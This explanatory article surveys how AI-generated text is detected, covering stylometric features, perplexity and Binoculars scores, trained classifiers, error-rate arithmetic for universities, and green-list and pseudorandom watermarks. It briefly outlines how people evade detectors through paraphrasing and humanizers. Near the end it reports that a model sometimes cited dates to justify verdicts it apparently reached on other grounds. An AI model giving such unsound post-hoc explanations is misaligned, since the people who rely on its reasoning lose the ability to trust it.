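# Detecting AI-generated text when writers adapt to the detectors

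## What does it mean to detect AI-generated text, and who tries to avoid it?

Detecting AI-generated text means deciding whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, wrote a given text. Universities run detection software on student essays, and *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill, 2026) names content moderation and hiring as other settings where a wrong answer has serious consequences. People who try to avoid detection include students who hand in a model's work as their own, sellers of fake product reviews and operators of propaganda accounts. How good a detector has to be depends on which of them it faces. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) points out that even a weak detector can prevent accidental misattribution, but only a strong one would stop a targeted fake-news campaign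 by motivated people.

### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score ℓᵢ for each token i in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is then exp(ℓᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(ℓ) over the whole vocabulary. After "She poured the tea into a", the token "cup" might get 60%, "mug" 20%, and thousands of others would share the rest. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. Both kinds of detection treat the finished text as a sequence of these random draws.

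A base model has learned only to continue text. Companies turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which it learns from examples of good answers and from people's preferences between answers. This also changes how it writes. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings to continue, in news, fiction, essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, and kept only continuations of similar length. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. Its competitor GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Machines wrote both sets of text, so these detectors mostly pick up the assistant's writing style.

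Other work describes that manner in terms of grammar. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart and Markey, 2024) found that models trained to follow instructions depart from the genre conventions that human readers know. This gap does not simply close as models improve. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared two generations of models with news writing from two periods. It found that the human writing stayed stable, while the 2025 instruction-trained models used a narrower range of words and constructions than either the journalists or the older models.

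### Reading the style, or checking for a mark

Stylometric detection judges whether a text is AI-generated from its wording alone. It covers counts of stylistic features, scores based on how probable the text is under a language model, and classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. Anyone can try it on any text without help from the company behind the model. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) write in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that it relies on differences between human and machine prose that may shrink, and that it does poorly on kinds of text it was not built for.

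The alternative is a watermark, in which the provider uses a secret key to slightly bias the model's random choice of words, and anyone with the key can test for the bias. Dathathri and colleagues built such a system at Google, which uses it in its Gemini assistant. Only some providers watermark their text, so text without a watermark may still be AI-generated. Providers could also store everything their models produce and search it for matches, though this means storing every user's conversations.

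### The two errors, and a misleading average

A detector typically gives a text a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the detector flags it. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of AI-generated texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little unless it is reported with the false positive rate.

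Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUROC. It is the chance that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is also the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, which makes it misleading when only low false positive rates are acceptable. A university that will tolerate at most 1% false positives can use only the leftmost hundredth of that plot, which contributes at most 0.01 to the total. A detector could catch nothing at a 1% false positive rate, catch everything just above it, and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

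Real detectors show a milder version of the problem. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) tested seven detectors on tasks and models that were new to them. One detector had an AUROC of 0.89 on a task where it caught fewer than 20% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) makes the same point with two imaginary detectors. One identifies 1% of AI texts with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, while the other is right 50.5% of the time on all texts. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first could ever support an accusation.

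The false positive rate also depends on whose writing the testers used. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents, each before and after professional editing. False positive rates differed widely between detectors on the same human texts, and the same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. Shill found a related flaw in robustness tests, which usually alter only the AI text. When testers insert invisible characters into that text, some detectors seem to improve, but they are reacting to the alteration. Detectors flag up to 98% of human documents that contain the same characters, and the apparent gain in AUROC disappears when the human text is altered too.

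### What a flag is worth

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them written by a model, and uses a detector that catches 90% of model-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. It would flag 900 model-written essays and 90 human-written ones, so about one in eleven flagged essays would be human-written.

Suppose that the students who use AI learn to disguise it, and the detection rate falls to 10%. The detector correctly flags 100 essays and still flags 90 honest ones, because the honest essays have not changed. Nearly half of the flagged students (47%) are now innocent. In general, if a share *p* of texts is AI-written, the detection rate is *d* and the false positive rate is *f*, the innocent share of those flagged is (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pd*]. Evasion lowers *d* without changing *f*, so this share rises. The university sees only that flags have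 dropped from 990 to 190, which it could easily mistake for a drop in AI use.

The share of flagged students who are innocent rises as fewer people use AI. Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023) reported on the first weeks of the AI detector from Turnitin, a company whose plagiarism software many universities already used. Of 38 million submissions, the tool rated 3.5% as at least 80% AI-written. This count includes the detector's errors, but if 3.5% of the students in the example above had used AI, 23% of flagged students would be innocent before any evasion and 73% after it.

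Turnitin said its false positive rate was below 1% for documents it rated as more than 20% AI-written. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI detection and why we're disabling Turnitin's AI detector* (2023) calculated that a 1% rate could have led to false flags on about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022. The university disabled the tool, also objecting that it had no insight into how the tool worked. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin has given a higher false positive rate, 4%, for single sentences. At that rate, a human-written essay of 25 sentences would contain one flagged sentence on average.

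### The first detectors

Researchers began building automatic detectors because people were bad at recognizing AI-generated text. Ghosal and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gehrmann and colleagues in which human readers did only slightly better than chance against the models of the day. Gehrmann's team also built GLTR, a tool that helps readers by showing how predictable each word is. Another early system, Grover, could both write fake news and detect it, and its developers argued that the best generators are often the best detectors of their own output.

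ChatGPT's release in November 2022 turned the detection of AI-generated text from a research topic into a practical problem for schools. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), published on 31 January, introduced a free public detector and disclosed its error rates. On a deliberately hard set of English texts, the detector caught 26% of AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. In the example of 10,000 essays, those rates would produce 260 correct flags and 810 false ones, so about three out of four flagged students would be innocent. The detector might have done better on ordinary essays, but OpenAI warned against using it as a primary decision-making tool.

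OpenAI also said the classifier was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, weak outside English and unreliable on code. No detector could determine whether a person or an AI had written a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, because the correct list is always the same. People could also edit AI text to evade the classifier, and OpenAI thought it was unclear whether detection has the advantage in the long term. On 20 July 2023, less than six months after the launch, the company withdrew the classifier, citing its low accuracy. Bloomberg later reported that OpenAI was holding back another detection tool, partly out of concern for groups such as students who write in English as a second language.

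### A ladder of adversaries

Evasion ranges from swapping a few words to training a new model. A detector that withstands one method may fail completely against another, so it helps to rank adversaries by effort.

1. **No change.** The writer submits the model's text as it came. In a contest that Roy, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the Counter Turing Test*, describe, entrants had to separate New York Times articles from versions by six models. The best entry scored a perfect 1.0 on F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and the top five all exceeded 0.99. Training and test texts came from the same collection, which is about as easy as detection gets.

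2. **Light editing.** The writer changes some words, or asks the model for a less machine-like manner. Tufts and colleagues tried requests of this kind, such as an average user might make, and concluded that moderate effort significantly evades detection.

3. **One paraphrase.** A second program rewords the whole text once and keeps the meaning. Early results were dramatic: Ghosal and colleagues cite a 71% loss of accuracy for one type of detector. Shill's tests in 2026 suggest that the threat has aged, since a paraphrasing model common in earlier research no longer got past most of the nine detectors.

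4. **Rewriting guided by detector scores.** The adversary checks each change against a detector and keeps those that lower the score. Tufts and colleagues report an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which word substitution of this sort pushed one detector's detection rate below 5% at a 40% false positive rate. Flagging 40% of all texts at random would have caught eight times as many.

5. **A model trained against detectors.** The adversary builds detection into the training of the rewriting tool, so that escaping becomes part of what the tool learns to do. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, mention a 2025 system of this type that evaded commercial detectors already in use.

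People who rewrite text based on detector scores, or who train a tool against detectors, are adaptive adversaries, meaning that they respond to how the detector works. Students without the skill to do either can buy humanizers, which are tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written. Rewriting based on scores requires some access to a detector or a good imitation of one, so detector companies have a reason to keep theirs closed. Turnitin declined to let Bloomberg test its service. Such secrecy may make evasion harder, but it also keeps outsiders from checking the error rates.

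### When a person and a model both wrote it

All these measures assume each text has one author. Much writing now has two, as when a model polishes a student's essay or a student revises a model's draft. Perrone and Romano separate the origin of the content from the origin of the wording. They took 1,800 human texts and had four models write on the same topics, rewrite the human texts, and rewrite their own output. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector Binoculars flagged 93.5% of the direct AI texts, 83.0% of the AI texts rewritten by a model, and 15.1% of the human texts rewritten by a model.

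Whether 15.1% is good or bad depends on what the detector is for. Perrone and Romano count it as a detection rate, which makes it a failure. Under a rule that lets students use AI to polish their own work, it would be an alarming false positive rate. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) treats flags on AI-polished text as errors. After a model had made only extremely minor edits to human texts, GPTZero flagged 64.71% of them and Pangram 42.56%. Even small edits by a model can change the wording substantially. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models cut pronouns by 31–56% even in minimal edits, whereas human revisers typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

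One option is to define "AI-generated" by quantity. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, label a document as AI if the model's share of its tokens reaches a threshold τ. An essay with 30% AI tokens therefore counts as AI at τ = 0.2 but human at τ = 0.5. To study natural collaboration, they logged 99 people writing with and without a model. The resulting texts averaged about 51% AI tokens and switched between human and machine wording 23 times, so they rarely had a clear boundary between the two.

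*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts texts into four classes instead of two: human, lightly edited by AI, restructured by AI, and fully AI-generated. These are closer to the distinctions a teacher might care about. But paraphrasing scattered the two middle classes until they overlapped, while the fully generated texts stayed grouped together.

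Many real policies depend on what the writer used AI for, which neither a threshold nor a set of classes captures. Dycke and colleagues tested detectors on a rule that permits AI for polishing language and forbids it for anything else. Pangram and GPTZero had F1 scores above 0.9 at finding documents in which most tokens were AI-generated. Their scores fell to about 0.25 when the task was, in effect, to find the sentences that broke the rule, because a permitted sentence and a forbidden one can read exactly alike.

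## How can software recognise AI writing from its style?

Software can recognise AI writing by its style only if models use words differently from people. AI assistants do, largely because of post-training. Detectors look for the difference using feature counts, probability scores or trained classifiers, and some have a model rewrite the text to see how much changes.

### Why there is a style to detect

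A base model learns by predicting human text. For each human text x, the training penalty is −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the model gives that text. If p is the distribution of human writing, the average penalty is H(p) + KL(p‖q). H(p), the entropy of human writing, does not depend on the model, so training can lower the average penalty only by reducing KL(p‖q). This term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one, and it is zero only when the two are identical. A perfect base model would therefore write text that no detector could distinguish from the human text it learned from. Real base models fall short of that, but training brings them closer to it.

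Post-training, unlike pretraining, aims for answers that people prefer. In one common method, the model receives a reward r for each answer, based on those preferences, and a penalty for departing from the base model. The ideal result gives each answer y a probability proportional to q(y)·exp(r(y)/β), where q(y) is the answer's probability under the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.5, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 7.4. A mild preference among raters for polished answers can therefore become a strong tendency in the model's writing.

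Anand and colleagues measured this shift without a detector. For each word of a text, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in a large collection of writing from before 2023, then averaged the lengths. In all five kinds of writing, human continuations overlapped with the collection most, base models' continuations less, and post-trained models' least. The gap between base and post-trained models is better evidence of the shift, because the collection may contain the sources of some of the human texts.

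Some of the habits are easy to name. Reinhart and Markey measured how often 66 linguistic features appear in human and AI text, and *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises the largest differences. Models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses ("smiling at the crowd") two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations (nouns made from other words, such as "implementation") 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate.

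Stylistic habits also vary between models. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that there is no single "AI language", and that base models generally match the styles of human genres better than instruction-trained models do. A detector that has learned one model's habits may therefore miss text from another.

### Counting features

Scholars of disputed authorship have long counted features that writers hardly notice in their own prose. Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" are useful because their frequency varies less with topic than other words' frequency does. A standard measure, Burrows' Delta, takes the most common words in a collection and converts each word's frequency in a text into a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the collection's average. The Delta between two texts is the average absolute difference between their z-scores, and a small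 value suggests a shared author. Scholars also traditionally measure sentence length, vocabulary richness and readability.

The same counts distinguish human writing from AI writing. In scientific writing, for example, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication* (2026) found that human texts contain more stopwords (very common words, mostly function words), while AI versions are denser in content.

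In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) tested how well simple counts can identify AI writing. They collected about 45,000 English texts by people and eight models: encyclopedia entries, how-to guides, scientific abstracts, and answers and stories from Reddit. For each text they computed 14 features, x₁ to x₁₄. Their classifier multiplies each feature by a learned weight βᵢ, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of AI authorship, σ(β₀ + Σβᵢxᵢ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). On balanced test sets, where guessing would be right half the time, accuracy was above 90% for every kind of text and for seven of the eight models, and 79% for the eighth, GPT-OSS 120B.

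Much of the detection relied on two features, lexical diversity and entropy. AI texts averaged two standard deviations above human texts in lexical diversity, which is high when a text repeats few of its words. They averaged one standard deviation higher in entropy, −Σ f(w) log f(w), where f(w) is the share of the text's words that are the word w. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* found a narrower vocabulary in newer models, but the findings may be compatible, because the two studies used different models and different measures. A model can also avoid repeating words within each text while using the same words across thousands of texts.

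Anyone can inspect a feature-based detector and see why it flagged a text, but 90% accuracy is still too low for accusations. If the detector misclassified human and AI texts at the same rate, the university in the earlier example would wrongly flag 900 of its 9,000 honest essays. AI-edited text is even harder to detect from feature counts. Shan and colleagues found that AI-edited texts had slightly higher lexical diversity but lower entropy than their human originals. The counts distinguished edited text from fully generated text fairly well, but from human writing much less well.

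### Scoring how probable the text is

Probability-based detectors run a text through a language model and record the probability p of each token given the text before it. The simplest score is the average of −log p over all the tokens, which is higher when the text is less predictable. The exponential of this average is called perplexity. AI text tends to score low because assistants favour likely words, but much plain or formulaic human writing also scores low.

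DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by comparing a text with slightly altered copies of itself. Another model replaces some of the words, producing k copies x̃₁ to x̃ₖ, and the score is

d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) Σⱼ log p(x̃ⱼ).

AI text should sit near a local peak of probability, which Roy and colleagues describe as negative curvature. The model generates words to which it assigns high probability, so almost any replacement lowers the text's probability. People choose words for reasons the model doesn't capture, so a replacement may raise the probability as easily as lower it. If an AI text has a log-probability of −200 and its altered copies average −215, its score is the difference, 15. A human text at −260 whose copies average −262 would score only 2.

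Scoring dozens of copies is slow. A successor called Fast-DetectGPT needs only one call to the model, according to *GPTZero*, that company's technical report on its detector (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026). Fast-DetectGPT compares each token in the text with the alternatives the model predicts at the same position.

Binoculars, published by Hans and colleagues in 2024, addresses the problem that the detector cannot see the prompt. If someone asks for a recipe by a lighthouse keeper on the moon, the answer will contain words that look very surprising to a model that has not seen the request. Binoculars therefore divides the text's surprise by the amount of surprise to be expected at that point. It uses two closely related models with next-token probabilities p₁ and p₂:

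B(x) = [−(1/L) Σᵢ log p₁(xᵢ)] / [−(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ p₁(v) log p₂(v)].

L is the number of tokens, v runs over the whole vocabulary, and every probability depends on the text before position i. The numerator is the average surprise of the actual words. The denominator is the average expected surprise, calculated with the second model, of words drawn from the first model's predictions. A low ratio suggests AI writing. For instance, the moon recipe and a human letter might both have an average surprise of 3.0. If the expected surprise is 3.5 for the recipe and 2.7 for the letter, their ratios are 0.86 and 1.11, and only the recipe looks machine-written.

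These methods need no training examples, which made them attractive when labelled AI text was scarce. DetectGPT is now mainly of historical interest, and its descendants have a mixed record. In Adam and colleagues' test on text from models of late 2025, Binoculars caught 42% of AI essays and no AI abstracts at a 1% false positive rate. Its AUROC on the abstracts was 0.40, worse than guessing. GPTZero, which sells a competing product, ran Binoculars with two scoring models from 2023 that it says no longer resemble today's commercial models. In Perrone and Romano's test, described earlier, Binoculars caught 93.5% of their own AI texts at the same false positive rate. The gap suggests that the method's accuracy depends heavily on the scoring models and the text.

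A later system, *AdaDetectGPT*, learns from training data how to transform the log-probabilities before using them to classify the text. This makes it less simple than the original method and closer to a trained classifier.

### Training a classifier on examples

Most leading commercial detectors are now trained classifiers. A neural network converts the text into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns these into a score for each label, such as "human" or "AI". During training, software compares the scores with the correct labels and adjusts the network to reduce its errors. The research group Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and how much it varies across a text, but GPTZero's own 2026 report describes a neural network trained on labelled examples.

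OpenAI's 2023 detector, since withdrawn, was also a trained classifier. Much of the progress since then has come from better training data. GPTZero's training collection has about 28 million documents, more than half of them news. Adam and colleagues describe a public dataset in which the human-written scientific papers were entirely in lower case, with stray spaces around punctuation, while the AI-written ones had normal formatting. A classifier could separate the two perfectly by checking for capital letters, without learning anything about style. GPTZero removes such shortcuts from its data and uses customer disputes to find kinds of text on which its detector does badly.

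Pangram searches for hard training examples with a method that Emi and Spero (2024) call hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors. A mirror is an AI text made to match a human one in subject and type, such as a restaurant review written to match a person's, so the detector can't use the topic to tell them apart. After a first round of training, Pangram runs the detector over large collections of human writing, adds the texts it wrongly flags to the training data and trains it again, repeating the process several times. Once a detector is right on 99% of human texts, it learns far more from its mistakes than from more random examples, most of which it already handles correctly. But the search can find only mistakes on the kinds of writing that the collections contain.

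The companies also label partly assisted text, in different ways. GPTZero first sorts documents into human, AI and mixed. It then divides AI into purely AI-written text, AI text that a model has reworded, and human text that a model has polished. Without the separate "mixed" label, a score of 50% could mean either that the detector is sure half the document is AI-written or that it is unsure about the whole. GPTZero also scores individual sentences. Its training minimises L_d + αL_s, where L_d is the error on whole documents, L_s is the error on sentences and α sets the balance between them.

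In GPTZero's own test on 4,631 AI-polished texts, the detector labelled 90% correctly, 5% as fully AI-written and 4% as human-written. When the company collects such texts, it leaves out those that a model changed very little or very heavily, which are the hardest to classify.

Pangram instead uses a scale, training its detector on human texts that models have edited to varying degrees. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) divides the resulting score at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 into human, lightly assisted, moderately assisted and AI. GPTZero could therefore label a polished essay "AI" while Pangram labels the same essay "lightly assisted", even if both detectors correctly identified how it was written. A school that bans only fully AI-written work would need to know which detector's labels it was reading.

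### Having a model rewrite the text

Raidar, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a language model rewrite a passage while keeping its meaning. Software then calculates the edit distance between the two versions, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Models usually change human text more than AI-generated text, which they tend to leave almost unchanged because it is already in the style they produce.

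Roy and colleagues used a version of this method as the baseline in their contest on New York Times articles. It reached an F1 of 0.53 with the threshold they adopted and 0.85 with a different one. The winning entry, a group of trained classifiers, got a perfect score. Another team combined rewriting distances with counts of text features and found the counts more useful. The third-placed entry relied on counted features and word frequencies and still scored 0.996, which shows how well simple methods can do when the test resembles the training data.

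The baseline did much worse at naming which of six models had written a text. The organisers had each model rewrite the text and picked the one that changed it least as the author. The best F1 was about 0.09, worse than random guessing. So the rewriting signal may reflect a general assistant style, or how heavily each model edits, more than a model's familiarity with its own text.

### Accuracy on unaltered text

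Pangram's makers report very low error rates. Masrour and colleagues write that Pangram 3.3 wrongly flagged 0.02% of 62,971 English academic texts and 0.49% of 12,769 poems, and missed 0.23% of 41,940 pieces of AI creative writing. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916 for the next version. A detector with those two error rates must have an AUROC of at least 0.9965, so the three figures cannot all describe the same scores on the same texts.

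Tests by rival companies can also disagree. Adam and colleagues used 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts of each of five kinds. They report that GPTZero caught more than 97% of the AI texts of every kind with under 1% false positives, while Pangram 3.1 caught only 87% of AI abstracts. They warn that results are overly optimistic when the test data resembles the training data.

Outside tests broadly confirm that the best detectors rarely flag human writing. A 2025 University of Chicago study by Jabarian and Imas, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, found that Pangram had "essentially zero" false positives and misses on medium-length to long passages. Epoch AI later tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human samples were written before ChatGPT by 99 established writers, and the AI samples came from three leading models given short, plain requests.

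Two larger tests mainly measured false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram on a random sample of web pages from a control period, when any flag was probably an error. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used human-written scientific abstracts.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. It is only partly independent, because one of its twelve authors works at Pangram and another, Jenna Russell, co-wrote Pangram's 2026 technical report. A third works at Google DeepMind, which makes one of the general-purpose models tested.

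| Test | Detector | Human texts | Wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2 | 495 blog, fiction and science passages | 0 | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero, May 2026 | the same 495 | 0 | 2 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2 | the same 495 | 19 (3.8%) | 1 of 297 |
| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* | Pangram 3.3.2 | 5,000 scientific abstracts | 1 (0.02%) | – |
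| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pangram 4 | 20,100 web pages | 2 (0.01%) | – |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 9,687 English documents | 0 | about 3% |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model | the same 9,687 | 1 (0.01%) | about 3% |

A detector that makes no mistakes on n independent texts could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as about 3/n. That limit is 0.6% for Epoch AI's 495 passages, and somewhat higher in practice because each writer contributed five, so the passages are not fully independent. For the 9,687 documents, it is 0.03%.

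False positive rates differ between detectors and may also depend on the type of text. Pangram flagged two of the web pages, while an openly available detector flagged 1,593, nearly 8% of the total. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 errors were on fiction.

At a false positive rate of 0.02%, the university in the earlier example would wrongly flag about two of its 9,000 honest essays, instead of 90. Even if evasion cut the detection rate to 10%, only about 2% of the flagged students would be innocent, instead of 47%. But most of the human texts in these tests are published prose, and student essays may be harder to classify correctly. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a teacher checked 278 student responses from before ChatGPT, and none were flagged. This is encouraging, but a sample that small is also compatible with a true false positive rate of about 1%.

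Misses are more common and less predictable. *Large Language Model Turnover* also had models rewrite human abstracts. Pangram labelled many of the rewrites as fully human, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences, and the share depended strongly on the model version. When Pangram released version 3.3 in May 2026, it acknowledged that some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human in the preceding weeks. A classifier trained on older models can fall behind until its maker collects text from new ones. Deliberate disguise also raises the miss rate. When Epoch AI had models imitate a particular writer, the three detectors missed 10–18% of the imitations.

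Two good detectors can disagree about a document. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, GPTZero rated as human an article that Pangram had labelled AI, and in the other 10 it was the reverse. Nobody knew the true authorship of these articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was right.

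### Experienced readers and general-purpose models

People can learn to recognise the style too. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired readers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles, some by people and some by models. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for their own writing was wrong on only one article. These readers had no special training. They relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, but also noticed formality and a lack of originality. Readers in 2019 performed near chance, and experience with the models' writing probably explains much of the difference.

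The readers also beat most of the detectors in the study, but that comparison is now dated. GPTZero's *AI Detection* points out that the study used a January 2025 version of GPTZero's detector and mentioned this only in the accompanying code. Five careful readers per document would also be far too expensive for a university with thousands of essays.

General-purpose models can now do the same job when simply asked to judge a text, though until recently they did it poorly. On a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o, from 2024, identified who wrote the prose correctly 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. The 94% figure counts human text polished by a model as AI prose. Fable made no errors on wholly human documents and was right on 96.5% of wholly AI ones, the same rate as Pangram 4.1. At standard prices, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per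 1,000 documents and Pangram $376.

The datasets were public, so the models might have seen some of the documents in training. Desai and colleagues checked this with 200 stories published or generated after the models' training data ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also had the models judge who came up with a text's ideas, separately from who wrote the words. Fable was right about the ideas 97% of the time on the smaller sample, which suggests it uses more than style.

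Unlike most classifiers, these models can also explain a verdict and quote the passages behind it, which would help a student answer an accusation. But the explanations can be unsound. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. On texts with human ideas and AI wording, its accuracy about the wording was normally 80%, but it fell to 35% when it used this argument. Yet when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts changed for either the ideas or the wording, no more than when they ran the same request twice. Opus may have cited the date to justify verdicts it would have reached anyway.

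## How does a text watermark work?

A text watermark ties the random draws a language model uses to choose words to a secret key. The text reads normally and contains no hidden characters. Because the provider plants the signal, a detector can look for it with the key and enough text to rule out coincidence, without relying on information about how people or models usually write.

### Counting green tokens

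The simplest widely studied scheme comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model produces each token, the software takes these steps:

1. It feeds the secret key and the preceding token (or several) into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a "green list", containing a share γ of all tokens, and a "red list" with the rest.
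3. It adds a constant δ to the score ℓ of every green token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

In the earlier example, "She poured the tea into a" had a 60% chance of continuing with "cup" and a 20% chance of "mug". Suppose "mug" is green, "cup" is red, and the remaining 20% is split evenly between the lists. With δ = 2, the software multiplies each green token's probability by e², about 7.4, then rescales the total to 100%. "Mug" rises to 51% and "cup" falls to 21%. The lists change with the preceding word, so "cup" might be green elsewhere, and the scheme does not favour the same words throughout a text.

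Kirchenbauer and colleagues first considered banning red tokens, but a model that had written "Barack" might then be unable to write "Obama". Adding δ mostly avoids this problem. A red token with a probability of 99% still has a probability of at least 93% after δ is added, even if every alternative is green.

To check a text, the detector rebuilds the lists from the key and the words on the page, then counts the green tokens. It does not need the model. A writer who doesn't know the key will land on green about a share γ of the time, so among N tokens the expected number is γN, with a standard deviation of √(γ(1 − γ)N). If the text contains G green tokens, the test score is

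z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N).

In a 200-token text with γ = 0.5, chance alone would make about 100 tokens green, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If 130 are green, z = 30/7.07 = 4.24. Unwatermarked text would score that high about once in 100,000 times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. They tested this threshold with δ = 2 on 200-token passages that a small model wrote from news prompts. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, or z = 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of them.

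This false positive rate is calculated, whereas the makers of a stylometric detector have to measure its rate on samples of human writing, and that rate may be higher for writers the samples leave out. A watermark's lists are random with respect to any writer who lacks the key, whether a novelist or a student writing in a second language. At a rate of one in 100,000, the university in the earlier example would expect 0.09 false flags among its 9,000 honest essays, compared with 90 at a rate of 1%.

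The calculation assumes that each token is independent, like a coin toss, but this assumption fails when a text repeats itself. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an essay that names Barack Obama twenty times gets twenty green tokens from a single coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

### Changing only the source of randomness

The green-list scheme changes the model's probabilities, as the jump from 20% to 51% for "mug" shows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found a way to watermark text without changing them. He writes in *Theory and AI Alignment* that he had the idea at the start of a leave at OpenAI in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. A model that draws its words at random needs random numbers. Aaronson proposed replacing some of them with the output of a pseudorandom function, which looks random to outsiders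 but which anyone with the key can reproduce.

Aaronson explained the details in an interview with Filan (2023). From the key and the last few tokens, the function produces a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for each possible next token i. The model supplies the token's probability pᵢ as usual. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

If "cup" gets r = 0.5 and "mug" gets r = 0.9, their values are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 and 0.9^(1/0.2) = 0.59, so "mug" beats "cup" despite being less likely. The r values change with the context, and over many contexts "cup" would win exactly 60% of the time. This is because the token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is also the one with the smallest −log(rᵢ)/pᵢ. When rᵢ is uniformly random, −log(rᵢ)/pᵢ behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate pᵢ. Among several such events, the chance that event i comes first is its rate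 divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates here are probabilities that add up to 1, so the chance is pᵢ.

The watermark can still be detected, because a token usually needs a high r to win. A token chosen at probability p has an average r of 1/(1 + p), which is 0.63 for "cup" and 0.83 for "mug". In text written without the key, the average is 0.5. The detector recomputes r for every token in the text and adds up −log(1 − r), which gives most weight to values of r close to 1.

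Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares watermarking to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a random place, instead of rolling a die. The game is just as unpredictable for the players, but someone who knows the digits could work out afterwards that the moves probably came from pi.

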